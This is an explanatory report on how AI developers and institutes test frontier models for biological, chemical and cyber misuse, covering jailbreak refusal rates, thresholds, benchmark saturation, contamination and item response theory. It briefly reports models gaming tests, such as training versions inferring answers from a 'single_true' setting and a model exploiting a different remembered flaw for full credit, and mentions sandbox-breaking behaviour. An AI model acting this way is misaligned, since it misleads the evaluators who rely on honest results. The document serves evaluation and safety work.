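# Testing AI Systems for Misuse as New Models Keep Being Released

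## What misuse tests measure and why each new model reopens the question

Misuse testing examines an AI model to learn whether people could deliberately use it to do serious harm. Separate tests cover harm that a system causes on its own. Misuse tests are run on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and code, search the web and work through long tasks with software tools. Testers concentrate on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Nearly all the AI developers that publish safety policies set limits in those fields, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

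Most of this testing happens shortly before a release, and releases are frequent. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A result for one model may not hold for the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had three OpenAI models try to break into the same simulated company network. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

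### Three questions

A misuse test can measure what a model can do, how hard its safeguards are to defeat, or how much the model adds to what a person could already do.

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers switch off the model's protections, or use a version that the developer has trained not to refuse, because otherwise a model that refuses a task would look unable to do it. The UK institute's network test was a capability test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them, because the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards.

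Safeguards are measures that stop a user from getting harmful help, such as refusals trained into the model, filters on requests and answers, and account bans. A safeguard test leaves them on and measures the effort it takes to get past them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A capability test of the underlying model covers both products, but each needs its own safeguard test because their safeguards differ.

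A model can also become more capable and harder to misuse at the same time. OpenAI has a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, although Astra was much better at hacking.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the means they already had, such as books, search engines and colleagues. The added danger is also called marginal risk. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, compares the means of causing harm to rungs on a ladder. An actor already has some rungs (money, training, materials, access), and AI can add some of the missing ones. A model may explain uranium enrichment but not supply the centrifuges. The same model therefore creates different risks in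 the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state programme, so an uplift figure means little unless readers know whose uplift it is. In its network test, the UK institute did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

### Three methods

Automated tests are the cheapest method. Software gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and grades the answers. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, on practical know-how for virology laboratory work. Experts who took it as a baseline averaged 22.1%. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in the model's system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a release. Repeating such a test on the next model takes little effort. But Zhang points out that it misses the back-and-forth of a real project, in which a person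 tries something, fails and comes back with a new question.

Expert red-teaming, in which people with the relevant knowledge play the attacker and change their approach as they learn, supplies some of that. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight, comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With a panel that small, the choice of experts can decide the result. Red-teamers also attack safeguards, so a reader can't tell from the method's name which of the three questions a result answers.

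Human trials measure uplift directly. Researchers give two comparable groups the same work but let only one use a model. In a trial that Zhang describes, run by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, novices attempted biosecurity knowledge tasks with either several leading models or internet search alone. Those with the models were about four times as accurate. Results may differ for hands-on laboratory work. CSIS cites a trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage laboratory task.

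### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models and decide what the results mean for a release. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government department, tests models from several companies. CSIS would like its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to coordinate tests built around particular kinds of attacker. Among other outside groups, the firm Irregular specialises in cyber tests, SecureBio builds biology tests, and the nonprofit METR mostly studies how far models can work on their own. The UK institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outside testers' access is uneven. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment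 of the chemical and biological findings for Mythos 5.1, objects that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of those findings, though it had given outsiders a version of the model to examine for other risks.

### Thresholds and the rule-out argument

Test results lead to action when they show that a model has reached a threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer, or in some places the law, requires stronger protections. Anthropic published the first version of its policy setting such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, counted twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

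The definitions refer to people and outcomes, and the test scores come in only as evidence. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
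- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing them, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one.

A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks that exploit them, without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

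Developers cannot test for a biological catastrophe by letting one happen, so they have relied on an indirect argument called the rule-out.

1. To bring about the harm that the threshold describes, a model would need at least a certain ability. A model that coaches a novice through growing a virus, for instance, would have to be able to sort out common laboratory problems.
2. The test measures that ability, and is no harder than the real task.
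3. The model fails the test, although the testers did their best to get a good performance out of it.
4. The model therefore lacks the ability, and so it is below the threshold.

This approach is attractive because the test does not have to resemble the whole harm. It is enough to show that the model lacks one necessary ability, and a short quiz can do that. The argument depends on testers getting the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation, because a model can do badly on a test despite having the ability.

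Once the model passes, step 3 is false and the conclusion no longer follows, but neither does its opposite, because the ability is only one of the things the harm requires. Similarly, a medical student must pass anatomy before operating but may still not be ready after passing. Passing the virology quiz removes one reason to think a model is harmless, but it doesn't show whether a novice could follow the model's advice, get the materials or notice the model's mistakes.

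In February, when Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it called this position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also couldn't argue from those passes alone that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

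Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 as a precaution, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic later did the same with Mythos 5.1. It had decided to treat a score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1, said that full confidence was hard to reach, and applied the protections anyway. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but it means that the test no longer distinguishes a model slightly over the threshold from one far beyond it.

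Developers then try to rule out the next threshold, where tests are harder to build and the evidence is weaker. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 too, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch. The outside review agreed with the verdict but objected that it rested on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten people, three of them for chemistry. When Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but asked what higher number would have changed it. His question concerns step 3, because an outsider cannot check that the model failed unless the developer has said beforehand what would count as passing.

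Cyber tests can measure more of the harmful act, because a tester can stage much of it on an isolated computer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. The attacks are close to what the Critical threshold describes, and they are much better evidence of danger than a high quiz score.

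A pass on a realistic test still has limits. The UK institute's simulated network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

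### What might last from one model to the next

When a model fails a misuse test, the result rules out a dangerous capability only for that model. Its successor may pass, and the developer then needs a harder test, a different safety argument or stronger safeguards. Building a new test from scratch for each model would be slow and would make models impossible to compare, so it matters which parts of a test can be reused. The following sections examine four candidates: the test items, the measuring scale, the procedure and the threat model.

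The questions and tasks are the part of a misuse test that wears out fastest. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model builds attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Most hacking tests from a few years ago have also worn out. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to last for years now become saturated within months, meaning that top scores no longer separate models.

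A common scale makes it possible to compare a new model's score with an old one's. Irregular ran the same graded tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the hard tasks rose from 17% to 39% and that neither model solved any in the top grade, so the scale could still measure further improvement. However, small changes to a test can affect its scores. When Anthropic updated the software that runs its virology test, Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, and for its verdict they probably are, but a reader comparing models by a few points would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two versions.

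The procedure is the method for making and running a test. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench had new items but still asked the model to exploit real flaws. The company can keep making new tests this way as long as people keep discovering flaws.

The threat model is an account of who might do what harm, by which steps, and where AI help would matter. It should last longest, since a novice's need for materials and laboratory skill does not change when a company releases a model. But many of these accounts give little detail. Zhang found that one developer, Magic, specified an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, while others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", or described no attacker at all. Developers also rewrite their threat models. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold to fit the threat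 it had in mind more closely, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

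## How fixed tests stop telling models apart

AI researchers call a fixed set of questions or tasks a benchmark. Models keep improving while the benchmark stays the same, so sooner or later the best models all do about equally well on it, and the benchmark is then saturated.

People use "saturated" loosely to mean either that the best models get nearly everything right or that models have caught up with human experts. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that anyone with a list of scores can apply. A test is saturated when the top models' scores are both too close to separate statistically and near the highest score that seems achievable in practice. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the test has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread them out again. The definition leaves out human performance because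 models that all outperform experts can still differ from one another.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues compare the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. Their four-step calculation uses the two models' scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, as fractions between 0 and 1, and the number of questions, $n$.

1. Shrink the number of questions to an "effective" size. The benchmarks in the study ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and without this step the biggest ones would look precise enough to separate almost any two models.

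$$n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

2. Estimate the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a difference that arises by luck.

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

3. Divide the gap by that error.

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

4. Turn the result into an index between 0 and 1.

$$S = \exp(-R^2)$$

S is close to 1 when luck could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when it could not. The study counts 0.7 and above as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high.

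Suppose a test has 400 questions, so its effective size is 20. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the standard error of the gap is about 7.5 percentage points. The 2-point gap is only 0.27 standard errors, and S is about 0.93. If the fifth-best model scores 60% instead, the gap is 2.9 standard errors and S is almost 0.

The square root in step 1 is a judgement call. If all 400 questions count in full, S in the first case drops from 0.93 to about 0.24, which is low on the study's scale. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across their whole sample, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same one of the five labels. The index is therefore better for comparing how well two tests still tell models apart than for deciding that a test can no longer do so.

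The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. The study uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. On the same 400 questions, scores of 42% and 40% give an S of 0.98, higher than scores of 95% and 93% do, even though both models get most of the questions wrong. Anyone using the index therefore has to look at the scores as well.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

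The team collected benchmarks from 61 reports that large developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025, and from widely cited papers. They kept those with clear scoring rules and reasonably current public scores, and added some to fill gaps. The final set had 60 text-only benchmarks, between one month and nine and a half years old. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the questions were public.

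Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Age and size were the most consistent predictors when the team analysed all the properties together. The trend with age is small and isn't statistically significant on its own, as 43% of the benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five years old. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower S for the same gap. Longer tests are still useful in practice because they can detect smaller differences.

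Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and several still separated the best models after years of use. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so it is hard to say how much of their greater saturation is due to who wrote the questions.

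The study compared older and newer benchmarks at one point in time and did not track any of them as they aged. Most of the benchmarks were general tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding, and the study excluded tests with images, such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

General benchmarks are used to rank models, but misuse tests are used to show that a model is below a threshold. A misuse test can stop serving this purpose long before the scores bunch together. If experts score 40% on a test and five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the test still ranks the models, but it can't show that any of them is below expert level.

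### The biology question sets

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025) reviewed how eight developers tested whether their models could help with biological weapons. The most common tests were three public question sets.

- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Many read like a science quiz. Its designers wanted a tool for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, which may be why practical laboratory work gets little attention.
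- LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would be a useful assistant in ordinary biology. One part, ProtocolQA, inserts errors into published laboratory protocols and asks the model to deal with them. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what a good score means.
- For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which experts averaged 22.1%, the authors tried to write questions whose answers are not on the internet.

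In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology benchmarks. By the time of the review, they had clearly passed the experts on most of them, and WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated. The VCT was not saturated, but the best models had already beaten the experts' average score. It could still be used to rank models, but no longer to rule out dangerous capabilities simply by showing that the best models scored below experts.

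Developers were slow to acknowledge what saturated tests meant for their safety conclusions. Anthropic said in the case of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its LAB-Bench test was saturated and could no longer validly rule out dangerous capabilities. According to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models omitted that statement and only described their scores as below the threshold. OpenAI's report on o3 listed four biology tests. One was near saturation, and o3 matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 just short of its High threshold, which concerns meaningful help to novices, and Stein-Perlman objects that the company never explained why.

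Developers are more candid in their 2026 system cards. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats Astra as having reached the High level in biology as a precaution, because it passed three of four tests. When OpenAI compares a score with the expert mark, it counts refusals as correct answers so that safety training cannot hide an ability.

| Test | Questions | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's comment |
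|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | none on saturation |
| ProtocolQA with written answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | none on saturation |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | could be saturated |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | may be near saturation |

Whether Astra passes the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. It declined to give full answers to about a quarter of the questions, and it scores well below the experts if those count as wrong but well above them if they count as right. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its adjusted scores to safety training. Because refusals affect the result so much, the test provides little evidence of what the model knows.

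On ProtocolQA, Astra scored below the experts even with refusals counted as correct. If finding errors in a protocol were necessary for helping a novice, this result would rule out High regardless of the other three tests. OpenAI didn't use it that way. That was prudent, but it means the company is weighing several pieces of evidence together and no longer following the strict rule-out argument.

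OpenAI is considering retiring the last two tests in the table, and had raised the same doubts about them in its card for GPT-5.6. The VCT stays, though it is also becoming less able to tell models apart. Anthropic's latest scores for Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 all fall between 0.55 and 0.59. Putting the two ends of that range into the saturation formula gives an S of about 0.94. Three models from one company are a small sample for the index, but even with all 322 questions counted in full, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is only about one standard error. SecureBio, which built the test, measured Astra at 57.8%, within the same range. Because these scores are far from 100%, the VCT may have stagnated without being saturated. That distinction hardly matters to a developer choosing between safeguards, since all these models score far above the experts.

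Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 calls its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging risk and relies on expert red-teaming for the rest. The company's policy had already moved in that direction. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the policy version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment.

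A test can also lose its value while models are still failing it. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, which is below even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern. But the automatic grader can pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that might, so Anthropic doubts that the scores, whether high or low, reflect real-world success.

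### Contamination

A benchmark can also mislead because of contamination, where its questions or answers, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Contamination and saturation often occur together on old public tests, but they have different remedies because contamination makes scores too high, while a saturated test may give accurate scores that no longer distinguish between models.

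Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of known software flaws, shows how this can work. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a flaw catalogued in 2023 and the patch that fixed it. Astra failed to build a working attack using that flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to break in. This earns full credit under the benchmark's rules. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of the same kind, guards against this by having a second AI model check that the attack used the intended flaw.

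OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench contains only flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still built working attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Memory may have inflated Astra's 100% score on the original test, but its ability was real, and a developer who had attributed the score to contamination alone would have badly underestimated the model.

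Contamination mostly raises scores, so it is less of a problem when a test is used to rule out a dangerous capability. If a model fails a test whose answers may have been in its training data, the failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. A pass becomes doubtful, but a developer that treats it as real will at worst add unnecessary safeguards.

Keeping a test's questions secret protects against contamination but not against saturation. The tacit knowledge test in the table above has never been published, yet OpenAI thinks it may be saturated. SRE-Bench is a clearer case, because it was already nearly saturated when OpenAI first reported results on it. It tests whether a model can work out what compiled software does without seeing the source code, and its 262 items come from 19 programs that the benchmark's developers wrote privately. Given four attempts at each item, Astra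 solved all but two, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Harder questions, fresh questions and questions chosen to defeat models

The obvious remedy is to make the test harder, and the easiest way is to keep the questions but change the answer format or the scoring. The multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, for example, was part of LAB-Bench, which Anthropic had given up on by early 2025. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require written answers, and a far stronger model still scores below experts on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no general advantage for written answers, so this change won't fix every test.

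Anthropic changed the scoring on a task in which models predict and design RNA sequences because recent models had become hard to tell apart on the original measures. Those were a model's accuracy over all sequences and the quality of its single best design. The company added accuracy on the top 5% of sequences and the quality of the typical design, and kept the old measures for comparisons with its 57 human participants. Finer scoring takes almost no extra work, but it can only reveal differences already present in the models' answers.

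OpenAI replaced two of its tests for the Critical threshold in biology, which concerns novel threats, with three new, harder ones that use unpublished laboratory data. The model has to predict results that scientists have already measured, such as how mutations change the way a protein works. Astra fell short of the threshold on all three new tests and on an older one that OpenAI kept.

These tests can fail to separate models even though they leave plenty of room for higher scores. On the older test, about the shell of a harmless virus, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, with the threshold at 0.600. On one of the new tests, about how viruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and Sol 0.43, with the threshold at 0.75. Only the protein test showed a clear gain, from 0.30 to 0.40. Perhaps Astra is no better than Sol at this sort of biology, or perhaps the tests are not sensitive enough to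 register an improvement. Akhtar and colleagues' account of stagnation allows for both explanations, and the scores alone cannot show which is right. OpenAI set the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them.

The two retired tests show how a hard test can go wrong. In one, models had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some versions of the model in training worked out that there was only one, because a setting on the test computer had "single_true" in its name. The other test used a second AI model to grade DNA designs, so a higher score could come from better designs or from matching the grader's mistakes. OpenAI dropped both tests even though Astra scored 0% on the first and 11% on the second.

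Refreshing a test means regularly replacing its questions with new ones of the same kind, as OpenAI did for ExploitBench. This deals with contamination directly but does less about saturation, since a model that can solve last year's questions can probably solve this year's. New scores also can't be compared directly with old ones, so testers have to run older models on the new questions, as OpenAI did with Sol, or link the two versions through a method such as item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty.

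Not everyone who relies on a test can replace it so easily. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in a slide summary also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulations can become outdated faster than officials can update them. They consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

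Dynabench, a research platform from 2021, used a different method, usually called adversarial collection. People write questions while a current model answers them, and the questions it gets wrong go into the test. When a better model arrives, they repeat the process. Akhtar and colleagues think this helps a benchmark last because developers have no fixed target to optimise against. Their support is qualitative, and they did not measure how much longer such benchmarks remain useful.

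Adversarial collection, or choosing test items because existing models fail them, also biases comparisons between models. OpenAI has a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacking programs wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refuses more of these prompts than the earlier models do, which OpenAI points out is to be expected. Some of the difference reflects how the prompts were chosen. Similarly, a biology test made up of questions that last year's model got wrong would exaggerate the new model's improvement. The effect is smaller if the test-writers use several models from different developers to select the questions, or compare the new model with human experts instead of its predecessor.

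Even when a test is new and hard, its highest achievable score may be unknown. Mowshowitz reports that ExploitBench is essentially saturated for Mythos 5.2 as well, while on ExploitGym the model solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%. Some of the remaining tasks have no solution, so the model's share of the solvable tasks is higher than that. Graders can also limit scores. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, another set of browser flaws, could not reliably trace an attack to its cause, which capped scores until the company improved the grading.

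### The cost of replacement

Every replacement test needs questions that are hard for the best models, and usually some estimate of how well people would do on them. Getting that estimate becomes very expensive as models take on longer tasks. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, considered adding 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours, or 80 full-time weeks, of specialist work. The researcher estimated that this would cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. The work also takes months, and models may improve enough in that time to saturate the test before it is used.

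One researcher concluded that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models. One reply is that good fixed tests are still possible, just more expensive. A million dollars is a large expense for a university group, but a company that spends billions on computing can easily afford it.

The evidence since then is mixed. SRE-Bench went from new to nearly solved within one system card, and the next generation of models got through the UK institute's hardest simulated network, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to do. In biology, however, Astra failed all four of OpenAI's current tests for the Critical threshold. Models may well still be failing those tests in mid-2027, but it is less certain that failing them will count as ruling out Critical capability, because the thresholds are so provisional.

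The cost estimate also applies only to tests that need people to do the whole task. When the answer key comes from a laboratory measurement, or from whether an attack on real software succeeds, testers can grade a model without paying anyone to attempt the task first. But they then have no human results to compare with the model's, which is why OpenAI had to ask experts what score would be worrying. Testers also depend on unpublished results. The scientists who provide the data will generally want to publish it, and once they do, later models may train on it.

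## Placing old and new models on one scale

When testers replace a test that is no longer useful, scores on the new test can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. Exam boards face this problem every year because they must write new questions and still compare this year's pupils with last year's. They can solve it by estimating pupils' ability and questions' difficulty on a single scale, which can stay the same when the questions change.

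### Item response theory

Item response theory is the statistical method behind such scales, and an item is any single question or task. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies the theory to AI, describes a common version with two parameters for each item:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

- $P$ is the probability that the model gets the item right.
- $\theta$ (theta) is the model's ability.
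- $b$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success.
- $a$ is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.

Testers see only whether each answer is right or wrong. They collect many models' answers to many items, and use software to find the model abilities, item difficulties and item discriminations that would make those answers most likely.

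Suppose $a$ is 1, the old model has an ability of 3, and the new model has an ability of 4. The chance of success rises from 95% to 98% on an easy item with a difficulty of 0, and from 50% to 73% on a hard item with a difficulty of 3. On a test with 80 of the easy items and 20 of the hard ones, the average score would rise from 86% to 93%. Two-thirds of that gain comes from the 20 hard items, and a tester who looked only at the total could easily miss how much the model had improved.

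The improvement is the same on both items when expressed in odds. The odds of success rise from about 20:1 to about 55:1 on the easy item and from 1:1 to about 2.7:1 on the hard one, a factor of roughly 2.7 in both cases. In the Rasch model, the special case where all items have the same discrimination, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every item. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, lists "test-free measurement" among the Rasch model's advantages. This means that two teams using different items should find the same gap between two AI models, as long as the formula fits the data and the teams use the same scale.

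### What the biology tests can still measure

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, applied this method to dual-use biology, which could help with both medicine and weapons. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined item response theory with a scheme for interpreting what the tasks measure, to find out what can be learned from benchmark data about AI's new capabilities. Many of the tasks no longer provide information, but some difficult ones still distinguish between models. The recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks.

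A developer can learn more from an old biology benchmark by looking at its hardest tasks than by looking at its average score. Item response theory can identify which tasks are hard for models, but a threat model is needed to judge whether someone making a weapon would have to do them.

Testers can also retire individual items and keep the scale. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts an item as saturated once the three strongest reference models of a half-year all get it right on the first attempt. The researchers then re-estimated the models' abilities from the remaining items, keeping each item's difficulty and discrimination fixed. Weaker models may still fail a saturated item, so it can still help place them on the scale.

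### Anchor items

The zero on an ability scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities the same. Testers therefore can't directly compare an ability of 2 on one test with an ability of 2 on another test analysed separately.

Anchor items, which appear in both the old test and its replacement, link the two scales. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 on the old scale and −1.1, 0.0 and 1.1 on the new one. The differences are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, so the new scale's zero is about 2 units higher than the old scale's. Adding 2 to every result from the new test puts it on the old scale, so a model with an ability of 2.5 on the new test gets 4.5. If the anchors were more spread out on one scale than on the other, the testers would have to stretch or compress the new scale as well as shift it.

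An anchor is of little use for measuring new models if they all get it right, or for measuring old models if they all fail it. The hardest items from the old test usually make the best anchors.

Linking old and new models need not take much testing, because a few well-chosen items can provide much of the information that a full test would. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 192 models on 5,255 items from eight benchmarks of harmful compliance, excessive refusal and truthfulness. Three fixed sets of 25 items were enough to recover the three underlying traits. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, could replace the whole set. Such short sets are less certain to work for dangerous capabilities, because these benchmarks test how models behave. A set chosen to separate today's models may also be too easy for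 the next ones.

If two tests share no items, testers can link them by running some of the same models on both, as OpenAI did when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its new hacking tasks. Without shared items or models, testers can't tell from the scores whether a 2023 model that scored 50% on one test and a 2026 model that scored 50% on the other are equal or very far apart in ability.

Average scores can also mislead when models have only some test items in common, because a model that happened to face easier items will look better than it is. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in simulations that averages could be badly wrong when models had answered few of the items and the items varied in difficulty, and that each problem made the other worse. Item response theory corrects for the difficulty of the items each model faced. The simulation findings still need confirming on real test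 data.

An anchor also has to measure the same thing both times. Suppose the answer to the third anchor leaks into the training data, and its difficulty on the new test comes out as −0.5 instead of 1.1. The average difference rises from 2.0 to about 2.5, and every new model ends up half a unit too high. Testers can catch this and drop the anchor, because it has moved much further than the others. If the answers to all the anchors had leaked, the anchors would have moved together and testers would not notice the problem.

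Like leaks, safety training can change what an item measures. When it makes a model refuse an item, that item starts to measure willingness as well as ability, as happened with the tacit knowledge questions that Astra declined to answer in full.

Giving a model a single ability number also assumes that all the test items measure one thing. Ai2, an American research institute, gives the example of WildJailbreak, which mixes harmful prompts with innocent ones that a model ought to answer. Results on the harmful prompts mostly reflect safety, while results on the innocent ones are closer to general reasoning, and an average hides the difference. Cyber tests can also give different results for the same model. AISI found that a recent open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks but only as well as the older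 Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. It was four months behind the best closed models on the short tasks and seven months behind on the simulated networks.

### Time horizons

An ability score of 4 means little to anyone who has not seen the test. METR uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time skilled people take to do the tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method in four steps.

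1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and where there are no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task several times. METR counts the passes and failures after checking for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty.
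4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve, which has the same shape as the item response formula:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(\ln h - \ln t))}$$

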